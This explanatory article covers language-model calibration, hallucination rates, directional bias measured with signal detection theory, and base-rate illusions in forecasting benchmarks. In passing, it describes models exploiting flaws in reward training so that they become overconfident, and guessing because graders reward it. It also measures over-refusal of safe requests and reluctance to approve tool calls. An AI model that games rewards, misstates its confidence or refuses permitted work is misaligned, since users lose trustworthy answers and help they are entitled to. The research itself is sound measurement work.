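AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lets a model decline. The firm's "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly and gives the share of the rest on which it guessed:

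hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

The hallucination rate measures willingness to answer, not knowledge, so a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, answers 6 wrongly and declines 4. Its hallucination rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Another gets 20 right, answers 16 wrongly and declines 64, for a rate of 16 out of 80, or 20%. The second model has the lower rate but gives nearly three times as many false answers.

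A low hallucination rate is therefore of little use without the model's accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes AA-Omniscience in the firm's overall index of model ability. The researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that the index weights the two parts separately, at 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination.

The test doesn't collect probabilities, so it can't show whether a model is calibrated. A model could estimate its chance of being right very accurately and still answer when that chance is only 20%, if its training rewarded guessing. If users can see a reliable probability for each answer, the model's willingness to answer matters less, because they can discard answers below a threshold they choose.

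### Proposed causes

One explanation for this overconfidence is that developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, any guess that might be right scores better on average than a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, for example, earns an average of 0.1 points. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that SWE-bench, an influential programming benchmark, counts only accuracy and so gives a faulty patch and an admission of uncertainty the same score.

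This explains well why models answer when they should decline, but it explains less well why a model writes "95%" beside a guess, because a grader who counts only right answers ignores the percentage.

Training on human preferences could account for the percentage. People compare pairs of replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind these people prefer. If they prefer assured replies, the model learns to sound assured whether or not it is right. Michael and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* summarizes a broader account by Xie and co-authors (2026), in which training a model to imitate example text tends to produce calibrated confidence, while training it to maximize a reward produces overconfidence because the model exploits flaws in the reward. *Position* (2026) also cites evidence that reinforcement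 learning, the usual method of training on rewards, can make calibration worse.

The reasoning models in LifeEval complicate this account, because they were much better calibrated than the chat models even though developers generally rely heavily on reinforcement learning to build reasoning models. Perhaps working through a problem exposes reasons for doubt, and this benefit outweighs any harm to calibration from the training.

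A third proposal is that models copy how people talk. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model learns how people express certainty but not how often that certainty is justified. LifeEval provides some evidence of copying. In it, 91% of the chat models' confidence values were multiples of five, a human habit, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. But rounding alone can't explain overconfidence, since 70% is as round a number as 95%.

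The three proposals are compatible, and they address partly different behavior. The first explains guessing, the second an assured tone, and the third the choice of numbers. To find out how much each cause contributes, researchers would need to compare models that differ in only one of the grading, the preference data or the example text. Comparisons between commercial models can't do this, because those models differ in all three.

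### Training with a proper score

If rewards can cause overconfidence, a better reward might cure it. The method of Damani and co-authors, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, has the model write an answer and a confidence c. The reward, as Wang and colleagues give it, is

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The first term may look redundant, since the second is already a proper score. But a model that earned only the Brier part could get a perfect result by giving an absurd answer and stating 0%. With both terms, that trick earns 0, while a right answer at full confidence earns 1. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward works out as

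p² − (c − p)²

The second part is smallest when c = p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. The first part grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

ConfTuner (Li, Xiong and co-authors, 2025) applies the same idea without reinforcement learning. It averages the Brier penalty over the confidence values the model might write, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model would write "90%" with probability 0.6 and "50%" with probability 0.4, and its answer is wrong, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. If the answer is right, the penalty is 0.106. Training then shifts probability towards the values with smaller penalties. Li and co-authors report better calibration on a range of reasoning tasks.

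Damani's reward is the one that lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error without improving its AUROC, because the model kept to a few high confidence values. Wang and colleagues prove why such a habit is hard to break. The push that training gives to a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already uses it:

push = (probability of using the value) × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

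If a model answers half of a set of questions correctly, and writes "95%" in 99 out of 100 responses and "50%" in the other one, the push towards 50% is about 0.002. If it used the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.05, or 25 times as strong. In three untrained models that Wang and colleagues examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%.

Their remedy was to fine-tune the model first on a wide spread of confidence values. They had to even out the target values, because 61% were originally exactly 0 or 1. They also had the model learn low confidence from its wrong responses without imitating the faulty reasoning in them. The gains in calibration and ranking extended beyond mathematics to general reasoning tests.

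### What trained confidence tracks

Better scores after training don't show what a model has learned to detect. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, using 10 open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without written reasoning. The researchers defined a model's true accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They then trained the model to predict that probability before answering, and tested it on categories of question excluded from training.

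Before training, the models' written confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, a clear success by the usual standards. The two figures aren't fully comparable, though, because the trained prediction was read from the model's internal state instead of its text.

A model could make such predictions by learning which questions it gets right, or by detecting how concentrated its probabilities are on one option, which Yax and colleagues call output consistency. Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88. If the 97% option is wrong, the model's accuracy is 0.01, the probability it gave the correct option.

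On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the predictions followed accuracy. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, they had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about unfamiliar topics, its predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance.

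When models were trained on arithmetic, their predictions tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions moved closer to consistency as the questions became less similar to the training data. Predictions also began to track consistency earlier in training than accuracy. The models seem to have quickly learned a general signal, how settled they were on an answer, and then separately learned how well they did on familiar kinds of question.

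Consistency is still useful on unfamiliar topics, because a capable model that consistently gives one answer is usually right. That is why the correlation between consistency and accuracy on the medical questions remained as high as 0.81. But consistency cannot reveal errors that a model makes repeatedly, which are the errors users most need to be warned about. Testing a trained model on questions similar to its training data would hide this weakness.

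Yax and colleagues studied only small models, which they compressed to fit on a single processor. A large model that reasons in writing might catch some of its confident errors by checking its work, which their experiment did not allow.

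## What directional bias is and how it differs from ability

A model is overconfident when it is more sure of its answers than it should be, and directionally biased when it gives one answer too often. Suppose a model answers "up" on 700 of 1,000 charts when only 500 of the prices rise. It has given 200 too many "up" answers, but we can't tell why from these counts alone.

### Four causes of the same surplus

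A model may prefer a particular word or a position in the list of options. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models questions in English, German and Polish and found that they leaned towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. People, by contrast, tend to agree. Position can matter just as much. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. The base version of OLMo 2 answered "AI" for 89% of the messages when the two options were in one order and for none when they were reversed.

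A second cause is a low threshold, meaning that the model says Yes on little evidence. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* gives the example of a person who presses a button on seeing a faint light and then learns that each missed light will cost money. The person presses more often, so hits and false alarms both rise, but sensitivity to the light stays the same.

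The model may also assign Yes a higher prior probability than No, perhaps because most price histories in its training data ended higher than they began. Or it may misread the evidence, for example by treating every recent gain as a sign that another will follow.

*Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* explains that in a typical two-choice experiment, one response curve can't show whether a bias comes from perception or from the decision that follows. Separating the causes requires a change to the test:

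| Cause | Change to the test | What happens if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for a word or position | Reverse the question or swap the options | The model keeps favoring the same word or position |
| Low threshold | Attach a penalty to false alarms | Hits and false alarms both fall |
| Belief that Yes is common | State the true base rate | The surplus shrinks |
| Misread evidence | Compare different kinds of case | The surplus is largest where the misleading feature is present |

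The second and third tests work only if the model adjusts sensibly to what the prompt tells it, which it may not.

### Signal detection theory

In signal detection theory, each case gives the responder some amount of evidence for Yes. The evidence is noisy, so true cases produce a range of values, false cases produce another, and the two ranges overlap. The responder answers Yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. In the simplest version, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes, both sets of values follow bell curves of equal width.

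Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centers. A responder with a positive c is reluctant to say Yes, and one with a negative c says it readily.

Both numbers follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. Put the centers at −d′/2 and +d′/2, and write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The hit rate is the part of the upper curve beyond the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the part of the lower curve beyond it:

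H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other gives the sensitivity, and adding them gives the criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The rain forecaster of the earlier two-by-two table had a hit rate of 0.781 and a false-alarm rate of 0.146. The z values of these rates are 0.78 and −1.05. So d′ is 1.83 and c is 0.14. The same calculation works for the two models that Hu and colleagues tested on a Chinese share index:

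| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecaster | 78.1% | 14.6% | 1.83 | 0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, share charts | 27.2% | 26.1% | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, share charts | 48.0% | 45.9% | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The two share-chart models differ mainly in their criteria. Moving Claude Haiku's criterion to zero would remove its lean towards "down" without making it better at forecasting.

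The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Researchers usually correct for this by adding half a case to each count and one case to each total, but the correction can make a responder that ignores the input look slightly sensitive. For example, the chart model that always answers "up" has corrected rates of 700.5/701 and 300.5/301, which give a d′ of 0.25. That value comes entirely from the unequal numbers of rises and falls, so it is safer to call d′ undefined for a model that gives only one answer.

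### When leaning is the right policy

A responder who knows that Yes is usually correct should need less evidence to say it. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* derives the ideal threshold, which is where the curves cross after each is scaled by how often its kind of case occurs and how often a correct answer to it earns a reward.

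With equal-width curves, the height of the true curve divided by the height of the false one is e^(d′x) at evidence x. If the base rate is π, answering Yes is worthwhile when π × e^(d′x) × (cost of a miss) exceeds (1 − π) × (cost of a false alarm). Solving for x gives the ideal criterion:

c* = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − π)/π × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)]

On a balanced test where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the ideal criterion, c*, is zero. If 70% of prices rise, the mistakes are still equally bad and d′ is 1, then c* is −0.85, which gives a hit rate of 91%, a false-alarm rate of 64% and an accuracy of 74.7%. A responder with the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion would be right 69.1% of the time, compared with 70% for one who always said "up".

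This ideal responder says "up" on 83% of charts, although only 70% of prices rise. With weaker evidence, at a d′ of 0.5, it says "up" on 96%. So giving the common answer more often than it occurs isn't necessarily a bias, and the best way to measure bias is to compare c with c*. If both mistakes were equally bad, the rain forecaster's ideal criterion would be 0.50. The forecaster's actual criterion of 0.14 would be ideal if missing a wet day were about twice as bad as a false alarm.

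### When the two curves differ in width

If the evidence varies more for true cases than for false ones, d′ depends on the threshold. Suppose the evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for false cases, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for true cases. With the threshold at 0, the hit rate is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 50%, so d′ is 0.67. Moving the threshold to 1.5 changes the rates to 37% and 6.7% and raises d′ to 1.17, so sensitivity appears to rise by three quarters even though the evidence is the same.

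To check for this, researchers need graded evidence, such as token probabilities, to calculate both rates at several thresholds and plot z(H) against z(F). The slope of the line is the standard deviation of the false cases divided by that of the true cases. It is 0.67 here and would be 1 if the curves had equal width. Researchers can also use the graded evidence to calculate AUROC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold or assume bell curves.

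### FLIPACT: evidence set by a rule

When2Call tests whether a model knows when to use a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini score almost the same on it, with balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on cases that need the tool and cases that don't) of 0.65 and 0.64. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that they have opposite biases, so Gemma should use the tool more and Phi less. Gemma's criterion is 0.76, which indicates a bias against calling the tool, and Phi's is −0.64, which indicates a bias toward calling it. Combined with the accuracies, these values imply that Gemma called the tool in about 40% of the cases that needed it and 10% of those that didn't, while Phi called it in about 86% and 58%.

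A criterion measured this way depends on the examples in the benchmark, so it can't be compared with one from another benchmark. Dong and colleagues therefore built FLIPACT, in which a fixed rule determines both the right answer and the strength of the evidence. Each question describes a physical state and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. The state has a value v, with 0 as normal, and the tool changes it by some number of steps t. The evidence score is how much closer to normal the tool brings the state:

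ΔU = |v| − |v + t|

The right answer is Yes if ΔU is above zero and No otherwise. A very dry room has v = −2 and a humidifier adds 2, so ΔU is +2 and the right answer is Yes. In a dangerously wet room, the same humidifier gives a ΔU of −2, so the right answer is No. An ice bath lowers temperature by 2 steps, which takes a slightly hot body from v = +1 to v = −1. That is just as far from zero, so ΔU is 0 and the right answer is again No.

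The main test has 1,880 questions, and the right answer to half of them is Yes. Because the same tool appears in states that it helps and states that it harms, a model can't succeed just by knowing what the tool does. Language models classified the tools, but the rule produced every answer.

Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted a curve to the share of Yes answers at each evidence score. The curve's steepness measures sensitivity. The criterion, τ, is the score at which the model is equally likely to say Yes or No, so a positive τ means a bias toward No.

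Among models that answered without reasoning first, 21 had a criterion that the test could measure well, and 18 of those were reluctant to say Yes. The median model said Yes to 47% of helpful actions and 15% of harmful ones. It hardly distinguished slightly helpful actions from very helpful ones, and it accepted 40% of slight overshoots.

Models' sensitivity on FLIPACT correlated with their sensitivity on three of four other benchmarks, at 0.67 to 0.70, but hardly at all on the fourth. The criterion, which measures directional bias, did not carry over consistently, so a model's bias on one test is poor evidence of its bias on another. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so model size does not determine the criterion either.

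#### Reluctance or a liking for "No"

A model can answer "No" too often because it is biased against approving the action or biased toward the word itself. To find out which, Dong and colleagues reversed the question for 16 models, asking, for instance, whether using a tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant the person should use it. The model's answer should switch to "Yes" if the bias is against approving the action and stay "No" if the bias is toward the word.

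The criterion can be written as τ_d + b under the original wording and τ_d − b under the reversed wording, where τ_d is the threshold on the evidence and b is the preference for "No". The average of the two criteria is τ_d, and half their difference is b.

| Model | Original criterion | Threshold on the evidence (τ_d) | Preference for "No" (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
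| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| gemma-2-27b | +2.50 | +2.80 | −0.30 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

All four models appeared reluctant under the original wording, but for the first two this only reflected a bias toward answering "No". Two smaller Qwen3.5 models had the same bias. The other 12 still had a positive threshold after the correction, although five of them had mixed or unusable results under the reversed wordings.

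The correction removes only one of the four causes. The remaining bias could come from a high threshold, a belief that suggested actions are usually unwise, or a reading of the situation that differs from the rule's. The last possibility deserves some weight because the rule ignores side effects. In one worked example, it counts an ice bath as a wise choice for a very hot body, and a cautious person might disagree. Dong and colleagues accept that people would label some questions differently, but they did not test anyone on the questions.

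The available options also affect the criterion. JEV, a commercial model, returns a probability instead of text, so it cannot favor a particular answer word. It was still reluctant on FLIPACT (τ = +1.35). On When2Call, it appeared to approve tool calls far too readily when its only options were to approve or reject them (c = −1.15). When the options also included asking a question or declining, c was +0.02.

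#### Moving the criterion

If sensitivity and criterion are separate, one should be able to change without the other. Dong and colleagues tried this by steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it answers. They derived the pattern from the difference between the model's own Yes and No answers. On 600 When2Call examples, steering raised Mistral-Small-24B's share of tool calls from 37% to 55%, moved the criterion, c, from 0.39 to −0.13, and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. Accuracy changed by no more than four points in any of the five models in the main experiment.

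Sensitivity also changed little, partly because the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. When they extended the experiment to 16 models, only four passed every check, including a comparison with random patterns of the same size.

Their training experiment is better evidence that bias and ability can change separately. They trained four models to imitate steered versions of themselves and tested them on six other benchmarks. The criterion moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they could score. On the five benchmarks where they could calculate AUROC, it stayed within about 0.01 of its original value. On QuestBench, one of these five, Qwen3-8B's d′ rose by 0.72 while its AUROC fell by 0.01. The slope of its line was 1.42, so the gain in d′ was an artifact of unequal widths.

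Lowering the criterion for answering "Yes" raised balanced accuracy by up to six points where a model had been too reluctant to give that answer. Where a model had been too willing, balanced accuracy mostly fell, by almost ten points in the worst case. On FLIPACT itself, reversing the question also reversed most of the shift, so the training had mainly taught the models to prefer "Yes".

Training on the correct answers raised accuracy on unseen FLIPACT questions by 17 to 24 points and made the models more sensitive. That gain did not carry over reliably to other benchmarks.

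### Misread evidence and stated base rates

Laubrock's November 2026 study compares six base models, trained only to continue text, with the versions their developers post-trained to act as assistants. The models, which had 4 to 12 billion parameters, judged whether chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries in German came from a person or an AI. Laubrock measured each model's evidence as the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers.

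Some models had a d′ below zero. Post-trained Qwen3-8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which means it judged the AI text more AI-like than the human text in only about 24% of pairs. A low threshold, a preference for one word or an assumed base rate can't make d′ negative, because each affects all the texts equally and leaves their order unchanged. The model must have misread the evidence. The texts contained usable clues, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies separated them almost perfectly.

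Most of the post-trained models treated long words and nouns as signs that a chat message was written by AI, but the AI messages in that collection used verbs more than the human ones did.

Laubrock also told the models either that 20% of the texts came from an AI or that 80% did. An ideal responder adds the log odds of the base rate to the log odds from the text. Raising the base rate from 20% to 80% should therefore raise the log odds of "AI" by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16, or 2.77, for every text.

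The base models' average shifts were only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, and the sixth, OLMo 3 Think, by 1.21. For a text that would have a 50% chance of being AI if AI and human texts were equally common, the ideal responder's probability would go from 20% to 80%. A shift of 0.18 would move the probability from 48% to 52%, and a shift of 10.93 would move it from 0.4% to 99.6%.

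So the base models adjusted too little for the stated base rate, and most of the post-trained models adjusted too much. Some of the excess reflects a general tendency to give more extreme probabilities, because the post-trained models' log odds also varied more from text to text. The size of the shift also depended on wording, falling from 10.65 to 5.61 for post-trained Gemma 3 4B when the sentence gave the human share first. Stating the base rate in the prompt is therefore an unreliable way to correct a lean.

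The stated base rate mostly affected the criterion, as the theory predicts. Sensitivity also changed, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction, and the change was statistically reliable in 28 of 72 comparisons.

### System prompts and refusals

When a developer tells a model to put safety first and it refuses more harmful requests, it may have become better at recognizing harm or more likely to refuse any request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested this on 13 models, counting a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe one as a false alarm. They varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) across eight priorities and three levels of detail.

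The average c was 0.30 with prompts that emphasized refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasized answering. All 13 models had a lower c with the prompts that emphasized refusing. At a typical d′ of 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

The prompt's priority also affected sensitivity (d′), but less, and most pairs of priorities did not differ significantly. More detailed prompts lowered the bias measure c from 0.51 to 0.36 without reliably changing d′. The choice of model affected sensitivity much more than the prompt did.

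The comparison between prompts is more trustworthy than the absolute scores. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave the ten open models 850 requests each but the three commercial models only 28 to 30 each. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the replies, and the final labels matched a human rater's on only 69% of 105 replies from the commercial models. The analysis also counts a clarifying question or a safe alternative as not refusing, so d′ here measures how selectively a model refuses rather than how well it recognizes harm.

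### Temperature changes both numbers

A fine for misses doesn't change how well a person can see a faint light. In language models, bias and ability don't always separate so cleanly. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, changes only the criterion. Three models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 answers in all. The model's own right and wrong answers served as signal detection's true and false cases, and the evidence was the average log probability of the answer's tokens. The criterion here therefore describes how readily a model's answers count as confident, not whether the model favors Yes over No.

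The criterion moved steadily with temperature, but so did measured sensitivity. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.75 at the lowest temperature to 0.86 at the highest, while trivia accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Temperature changes the answers a model gives without changing what it has learned, and Cacioli attributes the higher AUROC to a wider spread in the answers' probabilities. A likely reason is that random sampling adds many improbable wrong answers, which are easy to tell from right ones.

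The assumption that probabilities vary equally for right and wrong answers failed in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. They varied more for right answers, with slopes mostly between 0.5 and 0.85. A measure of sensitivity that allows for unequal variation still depended on the binning. For Mistral-7B, it ranged from 1.68 to 2.15 with equal-width bins and from 1.45 to 1.59 with equal-count bins, whereas AUROC was stable.

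Prompting the two instruction-tuned models to be cautious barely shifted their criterion but lowered their sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25.

These were older models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The scoring was also poor. A human check found that the scoring program had marked about 30% of correct answers wrong, often because they were wordy or used a name missing from the answer key. Cacioli argues that this affects every temperature equally because each question gets the same wordy answers at every temperature. That is hard to reconcile with the main finding, which depends on the answers changing. If the program marked more correct answers wrong at high temperatures, part of the fall in accuracy would be a scoring error, and the measured rise in AUROC could be too large or too small.

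## How a one-sided habit passes for skill

A model can be right 60% of the time about whether share prices will rise and still have no skill. People usually compare its accuracy with the 50% they expect from a predictor who knows nothing, but someone who always gives the more common answer can do much better than 50% without knowing anything, as Finley's tornado forecasts showed.

### What accuracy consists of

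Three numbers determine accuracy on a yes-or-no question: the base rate b, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. Prices rise in a share b of the cases, and the model correctly answers "up" in a share H of those. In the remaining share, 1 − b, it correctly answers "down" except when it gives a false alarm. Adding the two kinds of right answer gives

accuracy = b·H + (1 − b)·(1 − F)

A rule that always answers "up" has H = 1 and F = 1, so its accuracy is b. A predictor that ignores the charts and says "up" at random 90% of the time has H = F = 0.9. If 70% of prices rise, it is right 0.63 + 0.03, or 66%, of the time. A predictor that ignores the input has an expected accuracy of 50% only if the test is balanced or it says "up" half the time. A fairer benchmark is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, since that is the best rule that ignores the input.

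A model differs from the always-up rule only where it answers "down". Each correct "down" puts it one case ahead of the rule, and each wrong "down" puts it one case behind. A model therefore beats the rule only if more than half of its "down" answers are right.

### The same models when fewer prices rise

Suppose the base rate drops from 70% to 45% for the two chart models compared earlier. Model A still always answers "up, 70% sure", while Model B still varies its answers, with the same hit rate of 0.729 and false-alarm rate of 0.30.

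| | 70% of prices rise | 45% of prices rise |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, accuracy | 70% | 45% |
| Model B, accuracy | 72% | 71% |
| Model A, ECE | 0 | 0.25 |
| Model B, ECE | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Model A, Brier score | 0.210 | 0.310 |
| Model B, Brier score | 0.225 | 0.247 |

In the first month, Model A is only 2 points less accurate than Model B and does better on the other two measures. In the second month, Model A is worse on all three because it had no way to detect that the month was different.

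According to the formula, accuracy changes by H + F − 1 for each unit change in the base rate. This factor is 1 for a model that always says "up", so its accuracy follows the base rate exactly. The factor is 0.029 for Model B, so a 25-point fall in the base rate lowers its accuracy by less than one point. Testing a model in periods with different base rates can therefore reveal a one-sided habit that would not show up in a single test.

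Holding both rates fixed is a strong assumption, because it requires charts that precede a rise or a fall to be as easy to recognize in the second month as in the first. If Model B relied on recent gains, and the second month's falls mostly followed long climbs, its false-alarm rate might rise to 0.50. Its accuracy would then be 60%, which still beats the 55% from always answering "down", but by a much smaller margin.

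### An 80% accuracy that disappeared

Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, investigated a real case involving TimesFM, a model that forecasts time series. TimesFM is not a language model, but the accuracy formula applies to any predictor. An early version that Cheung had fine-tuned on share prices seemed to predict their direction with about 80% accuracy. Later versions, each specialized in one sector of the economy, dropped towards 50%. Cheung was suspicious of the 80% figure rather than the lower ones.

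To recreate the original conditions, Cheung trained a model on prices from 2014 to 2023 and tested it on 2024 to 2026, using shares it had not seen in training. Over 128 trading days, or about six months, the model was right 62.6% of the time, while always answering "up" was right 70.4% of the time. Over 8, 32 and 64 days, the model did worse than always answering "up" by 10 to 13 percentage points.

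The original figure was 77.8%, or 35 right out of about 45 forecasts. A rule with 70.4% accuracy would get about 32 right, so luck could easily account for the difference. The rising market is therefore the likely explanation for the 80%, but the recreation cannot prove it because Cheung does not report how many of the 45 prices rose.

A broader test covered three periods between 2020 and 2026 and two stock indexes, the NASDAQ-100 and the S&P 500. For the version trained on all sectors together, the margin over the always-up rule was never clearly different from zero. At 128 days, the model was 8.1 points below the rule on the NASDAQ-100 and 1.7 points below it on the S&P 500. Cheung makes no claim of statistical significance at that horizon because the model and the rule disagreed on at most 20 cases in any test period. The study used a single random seed and included only companies that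 are in the indexes today. Leaving out companies that shrank or failed raises the proportion of rises and makes "up" a better answer than it would have been for a real investor.

A model can score below the base rate and still have some ability to tell rises from falls. Suppose 70% of prices rise, and a model predicts "up" before 70% of the rises (its hit rate) and 40% of the falls (its false-alarm rate). It is right 67% of the time, 3 points less than a rule that always predicts "up". Detecting its ability requires measuring the two rates separately, as in the Peirce score, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from the hit rate.

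### Three models that vote alike

Agreement between models can look like stronger evidence than one model's accuracy. If three advisers are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 65% of the time. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) tested whether language models' mistakes are independent, using daily Buy and Sell calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. A Buy counted as right if the price was higher about a month later.

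The three models rarely all made a call on the same stock on the same day, but when they did, they nearly always agreed on Buy. Zhang defines a calm market as one where the Nasdaq-100 had not fallen over roughly the previous month. In calm markets, 97.0% of these joint calls were unanimous Buys, compared with 95.6% after the index had fallen.

The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.96. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ between three voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

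3 / (1 + 2ρ) = 3 / 2.92 = 1.03

The majority was right 59.9% of the time, no better than the average single model (60.1%). Three independent voters with that average accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

The high correlation between the models' errors follows almost automatically from their unanimity. When two models both output "Buy", they are right or wrong together, however they reached that answer. Two programs that printed "Buy" without reading anything would have perfectly correlated errors. The correlation therefore shows that the second and third votes added nothing, but it is weak evidence that the models reason alike.

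#### Why unanimous Buys match the base rate

Zhang models each call as the sum of a signal and a bullish bias, both shared by all three models, plus noise specific to each model. The call is Buy if the sum is above zero. As the bias grows, fewer signals are bad enough to produce a Sell, until nearly every case is a unanimous Buy. The accuracy of those Buys is then close to the base rate, which is the share of rises among all cases.

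Unanimity among models can be informative only if it leaves out a substantial share of the cases. Suppose 61 of 100 prices rise and the models unanimously answer Buy on 97 of the 100. At most 3 of the rises can be among the other 3 cases, so between 58 and 61 of the Buys are right. The accuracy of those Buys must therefore be between 59.8% and 62.9%, regardless of the models' skill.

The models' unanimous Buys were less than one point more accurate than saying Buy on every joint call would have been. They were right 61.9% of the time in calm markets and 69.0% after a fall, which is 8.6 and 7.0 points above Zhang's base rates. But those base rates cover every stock on every day, including those on which the models made no joint call. The counts in the paper imply that 61 of the 100 joint calls in calm markets were on stocks that then rose, as were about 42 of the 61 after a fall. Saying Buy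 on all of them would therefore have been right 61.0% and 68.9% of the time.

The rest of the gap comes from which stocks and days received a call from all three models. A Hold did not count as a call, so the models may have had some skill in choosing when to make one, but there is too little data to tell. Even if the 97 calls had been independent, a gap of 8.6 points would be only 1.7 standard errors, and they were far from independent because their month-long windows overlapped and technology stocks tend to move together.

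The individual models' accuracy also moved with the market. Claude's calls, almost all of them Buys, were right 48.1% of the time in calm markets, when 53.2% of all prices rose, and 62.8% of the time after a fall, when 61.9% rose. Gemini's accuracy went from 49.7% to 64.0%. Someone who saw only the results after a fall might have thought that either model was good at spotting recoveries.

Zhang built the trading system, chose the stocks and wrote the paper alone, and the period includes only one sell-off. The study is good evidence that these three models favored Buy in 2026, but much weaker evidence about how they would behave with other stocks or in a long decline.

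### Questions that mostly resolve No

Forecasting platforms ask questions such as whether a company will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. Most resolve No, meaning the event didn't happen in time. In a 2025 Metaculus tournament for forecasting bots, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, as do about 70% of those on the platform's main feed. A bot that always answered No in the tournament would have been right 80% of the time. One that gave every event a 20% chance would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

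When most events in a test set don't happen, any change that lowers a model's probabilities can look like an improvement. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) found that the simplest prompt produced the best Brier score, and that prompts teaching the model forecasting strategies made the score worse. The paper attributes this to the strategies raising the model's probabilities when most of the events didn't happen. If 80% of questions resolve No, raising every forecast from 20% to 30% worsens the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.17, even though the forecasts are no worse at distinguishing events that happen from those that don't.

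The choice of baseline can decide whether a model seems able to forecast at all. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* tested six models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them search for information. On about 1,500 questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, always stating the base rate scored 0.216, which implies that about 68% of the questions had the more common answer. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. They beat the base rate by 0.024 to 0.033, roughly half their advantage of about 0.06 over always saying 50%, which scores 0.25. The small model Qwen 7B scored 0.234, better than always saying 50% but worse than always stating the base rate.

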